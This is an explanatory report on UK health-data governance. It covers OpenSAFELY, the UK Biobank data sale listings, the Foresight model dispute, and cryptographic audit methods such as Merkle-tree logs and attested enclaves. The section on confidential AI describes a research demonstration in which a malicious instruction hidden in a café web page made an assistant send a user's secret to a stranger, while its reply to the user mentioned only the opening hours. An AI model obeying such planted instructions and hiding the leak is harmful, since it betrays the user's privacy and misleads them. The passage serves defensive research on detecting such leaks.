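Each OpenSAFELY project now costs £25,000 a year before VAT, made up of £1,431 for the application, £15,000 for using the environment, and £8,569 for preparing data and administration (NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* (2026)). NHS England calls this an interim charge while it works out what the service costs. The fee is small for a drug company, but a doctoral student may be unable to afford it.

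AI developers face a bigger obstacle because some environments restrict AI methods or the release of models. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* bars neural networks, large language models and even some older techniques, such as random forests, unless a user gets exceptional permission in advance. The ban applies even if the user doesn't plan to take the results out. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running health studies, allows some AI methods inside its environment but lets no model leave (UK LLC). These restrictions make sense because output checkers learn to look for small counts in tables and have no comparable rule for a model file containing millions of numbers.

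Computing power is another constraint. OpenSAFELY's team has an outline design for an AI environment, but said in October 2025 that it could see no obvious UK funding for it. Work in England could progress only once NHS England paid the GP software companies for more computing power (OpenSAFELY (2025)). NHS England's own environment was used to train a model, Foresight, but that project is one of the two failures described in the next section. At present, the design that shows outsiders the most about what analysts do also excludes nearly everything an AI company would want to do.

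### The case for downloads

Many researchers would still rather have their own copy of the data. Their best argument is that medical records are messy, and people find errors by looking at them. A GP might type a patient's weight in the box for height. A researcher scrolling through the rows would notice, but one who sees only summary results may not think to check.

OpenSAFELY users can write code to count impossible values, and its team pairs new users with an experienced colleague who knows the common faults. These measures work better for errors that people expect than for unexpected ones. RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) record that somebody asked whether the system made it harder to fix broken code, and was told that fixing it was slower but not harder.

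The Bennett Institute regards some of this slowness as an advantage. Researchers who can't browse the data have to decide in advance what to test, so it's harder to try one analysis after another until something looks interesting. This argument is fair for studies that test a hypothesis but weaker for exploratory work, where researchers get their ideas by browsing.

Downloaded data also remains usable if a platform closes or its contracts lapse, whereas a study that depends on the platform can be forced to stop. In January 2026 OpenSAFELY was not running in Optum's system, and a newly signed contract was the first stage of restarting it. OpenSAFELY's main contract with NHS England was due to expire that November. However, the code for an OpenSAFELY study is public and the platform's software is free, so another data centre could in principle install the software and rerun the study. The Global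 Burden of Disease project, which estimates the harm that illnesses cause around the world, has begun testing OpenSAFELY's tools in a US data centre.

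## What two recent failures show about secure environments

Operators of secure environments promise patients that their records will stay inside and that approved researchers will use them only for an agreed purpose. UK Biobank, a British research charity, failed to keep the first promise in 2026, when sellers on a Chinese website offered its volunteers' data. A year earlier, GPs' representatives had objected that Foresight, an AI project inside NHS England's secure environment, broke the second.

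### A platform without an output check

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. They gave biological samples, answered questions about their lives and agreed to let researchers around the world use their data, without names, for health research in the public interest. A report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which the board set up after the sale listings came to light, describes how researchers got the data (UK Biobank, 2026).

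From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a *material transfer agreement*, a contract that barred them from passing the data on and required them to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. Over the next 12 years, researchers on more than 4,000 projects received copies.

UK Biobank began building a cloud platform in 2020 because it would soon have the whole genome of every volunteer, and few researchers could store that much data. Researchers could never download the genomes, but they could download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default. It then marked all its own files as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing project workspaces.

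Researchers still had to download their results, and the platform could not distinguish results from copies of the data. Someone could open a protected table, save some of its columns as a new file and download that file as their own analysis. UK Biobank prohibited this and trained researchers on its rules, but had no technical control to prevent it. It had adopted the Five Safes, but it applied "safe outputs" by reviewing researchers' publications, after any files had already left the platform.

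UK Biobank had a practical reason for not checking files. Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and the charity estimated that manual checks would take about 80 full-time staff. OpenSAFELY checks its outputs with far fewer staff, but it handles far fewer requests, and many of its outputs are small tables of counts. UK Biobank decided to develop an automated system and in February 2026 invited companies to bid for the work.

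It had already recognised the gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go on the platform until output checks were in place. The diagnoses and other health data already on the platform stayed there without those checks.

### The anonymous email

On 14 April 2026 an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for individual sellers. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered publicly available summary statistics or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, and one of them advertised tables covering all 500,000. The public found out on 23 April, when Murray told MPs (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026).

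UK Biobank could trace the data because it keeps a record of what it gives each project, and the codes that stand in for volunteers' names appear to differ between projects. In the first case, its staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots from the seller and matched them against internal systems. This counted as verification because the hospitals under suspicion did not control those systems. Establishing what had happened inside the hospitals was much harder.

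| Where the data led | What UK Biobank could match | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | The seller's screenshots matched the hospital's project | The lead researcher said a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital | Codes in the listing matched their joint project, but a dataset linked to the listing matched one led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Chao-Yang's lead researcher said the dataset wasn't theirs, and nobody could explain the codes |
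| Tongji Hospital | An extract that a monitoring company obtained matched the hospital's project | The lead researcher said a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account, and that the employee's devices held no other UK Biobank data |
| MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis | A screenshot in its training materials matched a Soochow University project | A second anonymous informant alleged unauthorised use of the data and sent a sample, which UK Biobank could not conclusively link to any project |

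In the second case, UK Biobank seems to have obtained the dataset from Chao-Yang hospital, whose lead researcher had approached the seller. The evidence pointing away from the hospital therefore seems to have come through the hospital itself. UK Biobank banned the hospital and its partner anyway while the investigation continued.

The committee acknowledged that its account relied heavily on what the institutions and their lead researchers had said, with "limited opportunity for independent verification". The executive summary is worded more confidently. It reports UK Biobank's belief that, in all three Xianyu cases, people had modified the data and exported them from the platform, but the detailed account of the second case doesn't establish who exported anything.

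The claim that nobody bought the data is also uncertain. Sir Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told volunteers that "we were advised that no sales had been made". But Xianyu doesn't deliver data itself, and some sellers used a separate online storage service, so a private sale might have left no trace on the marketplace. The monitoring company obtained some real data, so at least one seller did hand it over.

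### What the platform's logs could show

The committee did not cite a log entry for any of the exports. The American company that runs the platform watches for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but its alerts come after the activity has happened. UK Biobank also had tools for finding its data on the public internet and an outside company that searched the internet and the dark web for it, but neither found the listings. An unnamed risk expert brought in by the committee concluded that without the tip-off UK Biobank might never have known.

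After the listings came to light, the platform company sent archived logs going back to mid-2024. UK Biobank had begun reviewing them when the committee reported, but warned that they might be incomplete.

These logs could still help show where the records for sale came from. Second Xiangya's project had run for several years and had downloaded data under the old rules, so the records might have come from an old copy. A large export from the colleague's account at about the right time would support the lead researcher's story, and finding no such export would count against it. But the log would record the colleague's account, not the postgraduate who was using it. UK Biobank had introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, but this doesn't help much if the account holder is willing to share both the password and the second proof.

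In May a member of the House of Lords asked what logs the platform kept of downloaded files, how detailed they were and how often anyone audited them. The health minister replied that the charity was independent of government and listed the steps taken since the breach, but answered none of the three questions (Merron, 2026, *UK Biobank*).

### The nine recommendations

All five members of the Oversight Committee already chaired or sat on UK Biobank committees, including the one that approves researchers' access. The committee's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped to manage the response and was one of the executives it interviewed. Its report is therefore assurance, though more candid than most. It recommended that UK Biobank should:

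1. report incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours
2. obtain contact details for all its volunteers, and be able to write to them all on the same day
3. commission an outside review of the security of its systems
4. review how researchers get access, how well it monitors them and whether to use tougher sanctions
5. set up its own security team to look for misuse and exposed data
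6. get researchers to delete data they have already downloaded, and audit the results according to risk
7. prevent any more downloads of individual-level data, with manual output checks until the automated ones are ready
8. commission research, with other organisations, on the risk that someone could identify volunteers, including with new AI models
9. review how much risk its board is prepared to accept.

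An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the recommendations were definitely strong enough, and that stopping downloads mattered most because the old system was "built on trust". That is probably right for future data, but stopping downloads does nothing about the copies researchers already have.

About 1,500 institutions downloaded data before the 2024 change. Around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it, though their contracts have expired. About 1,200 projects could still hold data legitimately in April 2026, the last of them until April 2027. The contract lets UK Biobank audit deletion, but the committee described a system that relies mainly on annual forms in which institutions declare their compliance. The committee did not mention any past audit of deletion. Even with audits, UK Biobank would check only the places where an institution said it kept the data.

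Old copies also end up online by accident. Journals often want researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have uploaded volunteers' data to GitHub along with it. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 takedown notices in late 2025. It now scans for such files every day, and it suspended a major US university over one researcher's carelessness. The committee gave no total for these exposures. medConfidential (2026) claims that "It has all leaked" and complains that the committee didn't say so. The published evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, but UK Biobank could answer it better by publishing a count.

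### The regulator and the reopening

UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and answered the regulator's questions by 5 May. On 29 April it was also contacted by the ICO's criminal investigators, who were looking into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a published result. The ICO's functions passed to a new Information Commission on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

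The platform closed on 23 April, and UK Biobank first expected to reopen it in early May with a strict limit on the size of exported files. A limit would make it harder to export all the data at once, but a few columns of data on 500,000 people could fit in a small file. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* puts all the tabular data at only about 20 gigabytes. The committee insisted on output checks instead.

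*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) then set out a plan for a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first. Manual checks would follow later in the year and automated ones by early 2027. Researchers would get back in only if they and their institutions had met their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects. This is a good use of UK Biobank's leverage, since an institution that ignored reminders for years may respond when its other projects are locked out. However, an institution could get access by falsely confirming the deletion, unless UK Biobank audited it.

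The platform was still closed in mid-September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on 22 October Collins said an independent cybersecurity company had found it secure, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a talk on the "staged reopening" for 16 December. In early December there seemed to be no public confirmation that researchers were using the platform again.

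### Foresight

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure data environment on hospital admissions, vaccinations and other records of about 57 million people. NHS England called the data de-identified, but they were pseudonymised, and medConfidential says everyone involved, including the ICO, agrees they were still personal data.

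The team took steps to control what left the environment. King's College London said that the model and the data stayed "under strict NHS control". Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supported the computing, but a project presentation, *UK AI 2025* (2025), states that industry partners could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions, and that the model's predictions had to stay in the environment.

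The researchers got the data through the COVID-IMPACT consortium, which is run by the British Heart Foundation's Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). Foresight appears to have relied on the consortium's existing data sharing agreement. The team knew the data were available only for research related to Covid-19 and told other researchers so twice in the presentation.

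In May 2025, the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described a model that could "transform patient care" by finding chances to intervene early. GP bodies then objected that NHS England had collected GP records for Covid-19 research, and that they had not known the records were being used to train an AI model. NHS England paused the project in June.

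### Was it Covid research?

NHS England says Foresight was meant to predict people's health after the pandemic. There is a reasonable case for this, since the pandemic disrupted care for almost every illness and a study of its effects might well need patients' full histories. A model trained only on Covid diagnoses would miss, for example, a cancer found late because a hospital had cancelled appointments.

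But this argument would justify almost any medical research on the same records. The researchers' own poster, *Foresight-SDE*, lists forecasting demand, assessing patients' risks and simulating clinical trials as applications, and none of these is specific to Covid. medConfidential says that the original press briefing barely mentioned Covid and that NHS England edited its pages to stress the restriction only after the objections, a complaint the poster gives some support.

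The dispute also reached the ICO. According to medConfidential, HDR UK told the regulator that it had made no decisions about access to the data, whereas the list of contributors in the team's later paper suggests that it had. The approval records should show whether it did, but they aren't public. An investigation took place, and medConfidential says the report doesn't seem to be public either. About 18 months after the pause, the ICO does not appear to have announced any finding.

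### The August 2026 preprint

The researchers published a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the environment because the team had not requested output checking for any before the pause. The group asks what the team based its 2025 claims of success on. It argues that the researchers must produce checked results, admit that the publicity had no basis, or admit that they bypassed the rules on outputs.

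The challenge is fair, though some of the publicity was about what the model might do one day. ZME Science reported that Chris Tomlinson, who led the work at UCL, spoke at the launch of the model's "real potential". If the team did rely on results it had seen inside the environment, the episode shows that output checking can't stop researchers from telling journalists what they remember, because staff only inspect files.

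medConfidential also doubts that outsiders can know which data went into the model. It says that the consortium had no internal barriers, so every project could reach every dataset the consortium held. The preprint's list of datasets omits a Covid ethnicity dataset that medConfidential expected to find there. This may only mean that the team didn't use it. The public figures vary as well. The presentation gives 57 million people and about 8 billion medical events, while the poster gives 51 million people and 13 billion events. These may describe different versions of the model. NHS England could probably clear up both points from its logs and the training code, without releasing any patient data.

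### Exports and purposes

An output check would very likely have stopped the UK Biobank exports, because a table with one row per volunteer is easy to recognise. Foresight's environment had an output check, but it made no difference because the model never left the environment.

Better monitoring would not have caught Foresight either. NHS England almost certainly knew about the training, since it promoted the result and its environment had gained a cluster of specialised processors for the project. Its logs would have shown approved people using approved data, so anyone inspecting them for unauthorised activity would have found none, as with the contractors on the Federated Data Platform. The GP bodies had a different reason to check how the records were used, because GPs had supplied them on the understanding that they were for Covid research. But the GP bodies seem to have learned of the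 training only from the publicity, when the model already existed.

In both cases, the warning came from people outside the organisation running the environment. UK Biobank was lucky that a stranger spotted the listing and reported it. The GPs depended less on luck because the Foresight team had announced its work, but if the team had said nothing, the GPs might never have found out.

A public log like OpenSAFELY's would have helped, because GP bodies could have seen the training job before any launch. But they could not have told from the log whether the job counted as Covid research, since the code for training a general medical model would look the same either way. Someone has to make that judgement, preferably before the work starts and without a stake in the project. The GP representatives who now consider new OpenSAFELY projects do something like this. If a similar group had reviewed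 Foresight on its own merits, instead of under a consortium's broad agreement, the argument would probably have happened before the training.

The Foresight failure would be easier to fix than UK Biobank's. NHS England controls the environment that holds the model, so it could delete the model and let an auditor confirm the deletion, whereas UK Biobank cannot recall a file from a stranger's computer. NHS England does not seem to have said what it will do.

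The purposes can also change. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government approved the use of coded GP data by UK Biobank's researchers. The volunteers had consented to the use of their health records, whereas the patients in Foresight had not been asked. In *The Biobank Direction* (2025), medConfidential nevertheless objects that the data come from the collection GPs were told was for the pandemic only. UK Biobank must have working output checks before any of the GP data goes on the platform.

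## What cryptography can prove about access and computation

DeepMind, NHS England and UK Biobank's platform supplier all kept access logs, but in each case an outsider had to trust that nobody had changed the log before showing it. Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. DeepMind proposed using it this way in March 2017, while the ICO was still investigating the transfer of records from the Royal Free.

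### DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit

Suleyman and Laurie (2017), in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*, described a ledger to which DeepMind's systems would add an entry whenever they used a hospital's data. Each entry would record what was done and why, for example that software had checked a blood test against the national formula for kidney injury. Nobody could erase an entry, and a third party could confirm that nobody had altered one. Hospital staff would search the ledger through a website in real time and could set alarms for unusual activity. Hospitals might eventually give patients access too.

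Like a blockchain, the type of shared record behind Bitcoin, the ledger would let people add entries but not change or delete them. But a blockchain has nobody in charge, so its many participants must agree on its contents, and most blockchains require them to do large amounts of computation to prevent abuse. Suleyman and Laurie thought the health service could do without this because hospitals and national bodies could check the ledger themselves.

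They named three technical difficulties:

- *Blind spots.* DeepMind would have to prove that no other software was using the data in the background. They expected this to take mathematical proofs about the code, plus expert inspections of the code and the data centre.
- *Different readers.* Few patients would want a long list of entries, and a patient group might have no right to see identifiable records.
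- *Gaps between systems.* Records move between hospitals, suppliers and patients' own devices, so each system would need a compatible log.

Even critics welcomed the announcement. medConfidential (2017) called the project "vital for AI safety at scale". George Danezis, a security professor at UCL, said that such controls would make it harder for unauthorised parties to hide their trails, according to Digital Health News' *Google's DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears* (2017). A clinical analyst who commented under the article was more cautious, pointing out that clinicians often copy patient data into Excel to answer their own questions, and that a ledger of what the official systems did would miss this.

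DeepMind probably never put the ledger into use. In July 2017, DeepMind Health promised in *Independent Reviewers* (2017) to take the first steps that year, including logs of every access by people or machines and reports for hospitals. In June 2018, the company told the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel that it was still developing the technology and would "eventually" open the logs to third parties. King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company was "continuing to build" the system. There seems to be no later public information about it. Projects by IF, a design firm that DeepMind hired, shows prototypes of audit screens in *Human-centred transparency for healthcare data*, but they were fictional and used no patient data. The firm's work that reached hospitals was a device for logging in to Streams.

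### How a Merkle tree works

The ledger would have used a *Merkle tree*, which relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint called a *hash*. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible.

Suppose the AI company that received Millbrook's X-rays logs eight accesses, e1 to e8. It would build the tree as follows:

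1. Hash each entry, giving H1 to H8.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair. H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together.
3. Do the same with the four results, giving H1234 and H5678.
4. Hash those two together to get a single hash, the *root*.
5. Sign the root and publish it, or at least send it to Millbrook.

```
                    root
              /              \
         H1234                H5678
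        /     \              /     \
     H12       H34        H56       H78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
   e1   e2   e3   e4    e5   e6   e7   e8
```

If the company later changed e3, then H3, H34, H1234 and the root would all change, and the new root would not match the one Millbrook held.

Millbrook can also check that a particular entry is in the log without seeing the others. To show that e3 is there, the company sends the entry and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. This is an *inclusion proof*. Millbrook hashes e3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result matches the published root, e3 was in the log when the company published that root. The company could not make up hashes that fit a false entry, because it would need to run the hash function backwards.

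Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million entries is about 20 doublings, so the proof needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is about 640 bytes, which a patient's phone could check instantly.

Hashes can reveal short, predictable entries. Someone who received H4 could guess "Dr Shah opened scan 48,213", hash the guess and see whether the result matched. A careful operator therefore adds a random number to each entry before hashing it.

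### Why outsiders must compare roots

An inclusion proof concerns the log at one moment, while a *consistency proof* shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday, with root H1234, and eight on Tuesday. The company sends Millbrook H5678, which Millbrook combines with the root it kept from Monday and should get Tuesday's root. If the company had rewritten one of Monday's entries overnight, nothing it could send would produce a match. When the number of entries in the earlier log is not a power of two, such as five, the proof needs a few more hashes.

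Millbrook needs to have kept its own copy of Monday's root. If nobody outside the company has one, the company can rebuild the whole tree and sign a new root.

The company could also run two logs, one for Millbrook and one for the ICO, and leave an embarrassing entry out of Millbrook's. Each log would pass every test on its own. Millbrook and the ICO could detect this *split view* only by comparing the roots they had received for the same number of entries. If the roots differed, the company's signatures on both would prove that it had shown them different logs. If readers are unlikely to talk to each other, independent *witnesses* can collect and compare the roots.

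### A working example on the web

This method already protects websites. A browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real website by checking the site's *certificate*, a file signed by one of many approved issuers. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and obtained false certificates for Google's sites. Google engineers, including Ben Laurie, responded by designing *certificate transparency*, in which issuers submit certificates to public Merkle tree logs. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested. Trillian, the open-source software that DeepMind planned to use for its ledger, generalizes this design.

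Certificate transparency solves the problem of missing log entries in a way that health services can't easily copy. Since 2018 Chrome has refused new certificates that lack a signed promise from the logs to include them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a thief. But an X-ray is just as readable if nobody has logged it. Certificates are also public, so anyone can read the log, whereas a list of who opened whose medical records is itself sensitive.

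### VAMS, a log that patients could search

*VAMS* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a log for sensitive records that tackles the privacy problem. The UCL team designed it with both medical records and police requests for phone records in mind. *Improving the auditability of access to data requests*, a summary of the work, says the NHS's sharing of data with DeepMind may have damaged patients' trust in the NHS.

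Anyone who wants a record first adds a signed request to the log, where the data holder can check it. Everyone can see that a request exists, but only the patient and the auditor can decrypt its contents. Patients find their own entries by calculating a label from a counter and two private identifiers, one used by the requester and one by the data holder. The labels look random to everybody else, so outsiders can't tell that two requests concern the same person.

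Patients can also check the auditor's statistics. The auditor publishes a scrambled dataset in which each record becomes, for example, three partial copies. The true value of each item appears in two of them and a false value in the third. Patients can find their own copies and confirm they are right, and anyone can recalculate the totals.

The team built one version of the system with Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform for a fixed group of known organisations, and another with Trillian on a central server. They ran both on small rented machines.

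| | Hyperledger Fabric | Trillian |
|---|---|---|
| Time to add a request | 65 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
| Time to retrieve a request | 66 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Maximum requests per second | 40 | 102 |
| How a patient checks an entry | Replays the whole blockchain, or trusts someone who has | Receives an inclusion proof |

Either version would be fast enough for UK police, who made about 750,000 requests for communications data a year, or one every nine seconds of working time. AI training is more demanding. Going through Millbrook's 100,000 X-rays ten times would produce a million entries, which would take the Trillian version nearly three hours to log. A single entry for each training run, containing a hash of the full file list, would be more sensible.

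Hicks and colleagues assume that the requester and the data holder don't collude, because together they could bypass the log. This is reasonable when a university asks a hospital for records, but it fails once the hospital has handed the records to an AI company. The company then holds Millbrook's X-rays and its own engineers request them, so the requester and the data holder are the same organisation. DeepMind was in this position with the Royal Free's records.

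### What a tamper-evident log leaves open

A tamper-evident log proves that the entries somebody recorded are still there and have not changed since an outsider received the root. Three other things remain unproved:

- **That every access was recorded.** An engineer who copies files straight from the disk may leave no entry. Suleyman and Laurie wrote that they would "know" their ledger captured all interactions with data, but this was the first of the difficulties they still had to solve.
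- **That the stated purpose is true.** If the Foresight team had logged its training run as Covid research, nobody could have altered the entry, and GPs would have had exactly the same complaint.
- **What happened to copies.** The log ends where the logged system ends. It would not have followed UK Biobank's data to a seller on Xianyu.

Even a false entry has some value as evidence. The company cannot secretly change it later, so if an internal message or a witness contradicts it, a court can compare the two. The same protection would help ordinary log reviews, such as NHS England's monthly checks, at little cost.

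### Proving which software handled the data

Trusted hardware can narrow the first of these gaps. It consists of processors that can run a program in a sealed area, often called an *enclave*, which even the owner of the machine should not be able to look into. *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which software is running there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give a clear account of the process. For Millbrook, it would work like this:

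1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. The AI company starts its training program in an enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the training program. The enclave also creates a pair of encryption keys.
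4. Millbrook sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the software hashes, the enclave's public key and Millbrook's number, which shows that the report is new.
5. Millbrook checks the signature, and compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to.
6. If everything matches, Millbrook encrypts the X-rays so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them.

A hash by itself shows only that the software is some fixed program. To find out which one, somebody has to build the program from its published source code and get the same hash. Millbrook can do this itself or rely on others, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, inside the chip, are secret, so Millbrook has to trust the manufacturer for those.

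Someone also has to read the code, because an attested program that sent every X-ray to a competitor would pass all six steps if Millbrook had approved it.

Attestation helps with missing log entries because the approved code can be written to require an entry before it uses or sends out data. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI assistants, described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. Before any information about a user leaves the enclave, the software logs its exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and waits for confirmation that the entry was recorded. The log runs in a second enclave with its own signing key. The user checks that the assistant sends its entries to the log with that key, then checks for the same key when reading the log, which prevents a split view.

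In a demonstration with invented data, a user told the assistant a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. A malicious instruction hidden in the café's web page made the assistant send the secret to a stranger, but its reply to the user gave only the opening hours. The system did not stop the leak, but the user could find it in the log, which recorded the secret and the recipient's address.

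Shiina and colleagues do not cover programs that combine several people's data, as almost all training does. They also acknowledge that a provider could log a message in a code only the provider can read, but they assume it wouldn't because the strange entry would stay on the record.

For a hospital, the combination would improve the evidence on all five claims:

| Claim | Tamper-evident log alone | Log plus attested software |
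|---|---|---|
| Access | Recorded accesses can't disappear | Only the approved program can open the X-rays, and it logs each use |
| Purpose | The company can't change its stated reason | The code shows what the program computed, but not what the company wants the result for |
| Training | Recorded training runs can't disappear | A signed report can tie a model to the files it learned from |
| Export | Recorded exports can't disappear | The program can send out only what its code allows |
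| Deletion | No evidence about copies | Once the enclave has stopped and its keys are gone, nobody can read the copies it left behind |

From the right-hand column, Millbrook can also tell whether the company trained any *other* model on its X-rays. It would not need a complete list of the company's models, because no other program could have read the files. This works only if Millbrook never gives the company a readable copy. If the company already has one, even a perfect attestation report on its official training run does not show what it does elsewhere. Traces of the X-rays may also leave in the finished model.

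### Proofs that don't rely on special chips

Some researchers want to avoid trusting a chip manufacturer. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the input data, so in principle a company could prove how it trained a model. Producing these proofs takes a great deal of computation, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes earlier methods as limited to tiny or simple models.

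Spot checks take less computation. The company commits itself to a record of every training step, for instance by publishing a Merkle root, and an auditor picks some steps at random and repeats them. If the company had falsified one step in 100, an auditor who repeated 300 steps would miss it less than 5% of the time. But if it had used forbidden data in one step out of 10,000, the same audit would catch it only 3% of the time.

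The method in *Training Witnesses* also uses sampling, and is meant to show that particular data were *not* used. That would be valuable to a hospital, since statistical tests usually offer evidence only that data were used. But the method covers only the training run that the company submits for checking, so a company could secretly train a second model and not submit it.

### Attested audits and what they cost

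The same hardware lets an auditor test a model that its owner wants to keep secret. A hospital could test a supplier's model on its own patients' scans, and neither would see the other's files. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype at the University of Cambridge, described in *Attestable Audits*. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the score with a signed report. The report ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that their model is the one that was tested, which would catch a company that passed an audit with one model and sold another.

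The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. It cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), against $2.61 on similar hardware without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the hardware without an enclave. The team also had to use a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU.

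Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, and the slowdown it causes has become much smaller. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports speed losses of 35% to 63% on NVIDIA's H200 chip, with smaller losses on larger jobs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much smaller losses on the later B200.

| Test | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
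| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon enclaves without GPUs | 2.2 times the price of the same work outside an enclave |
| *EnclaveX* | NVIDIA H200 | 35–63% less speed |
| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200, standard settings | 30–40% less speed |
| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200, tuned settings | 1–3% less speed |
| Shiina and colleagues | NVIDIA H100 | 0.44% more time for logging, on top of the cost of protected mode |

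Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low figure, but they also published the unfavorable result for standard settings. The settings and the size of the jobs probably explain most of the difference between the studies. Moving data in and out of the GPU is the slow part, so a chip that calculates for longer between transfers slows down less.

In March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* still described running whole training or inference jobs in enclaves as impractical for large models because of limited memory and speed. Three months later, Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode did not reduce the B200's usable memory. Computing overhead no longer looks like a good reason to refuse an attested audit, at least for companies with the newest chips. Google has already taken part in one with outside testers, using one of its smaller Gemini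 models.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known system of this kind in everyday use is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle. The servers are meant to keep nothing after answering and to give Apple's staff no privileged access while they run. Phones send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect.

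The security firm Trail of Bits praised the design but said its guarantees to users were limited, because Apple made both the chips and the software and "effectively owns the attestation keys" (Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024)). Researchers could check what the published software did, but they relied on Apple's hardware for evidence that the servers were running it. By the definitions used here, the published software allows verification, while the signed statement about each server is closer to assurance.

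Apple has since partly answered this. In 2026 it began to run some requests on Google's cloud, using chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent manufacturers must attest the software on any component that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved, so that nobody can secretly add a machine that has been tampered with. It was phasing in these protections over the summer. Apple still decides which software its phones will trust.

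Private Cloud Compute shows that attestation can work for a mass-market product, but Millbrook's question is harder. Apple promises to keep nothing, so a researcher only has to check that the software cannot store or send out a request. An AI company that trains on X-rays must keep the resulting model. Even for answering requests, attestation is far from standard. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two of the main services for renting AI models, did not offer it through their ordinary interfaces.

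### Who holds the machine

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated such hardware. Its makers reply that they designed it to stop software attacks, not physical tampering, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes its purpose the same way. This reply is fair for the original use, in which a business rents a computer from a cloud provider that has little to gain from breaking into it. It is much less reassuring when the hardware is supposed to stop the machine's owner from cheating.

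If Millbrook's AI company keeps the servers in its own building, it has the physical access to tamper with them and perhaps the motive. Millbrook would be safer if an unrelated cloud provider held the machines, because the company would then need that provider's help to tamper with them. Keeping them in the hospital or in a secure data environment would be safer still. Attestation would then prove to patients and regulators what the hospital was running.

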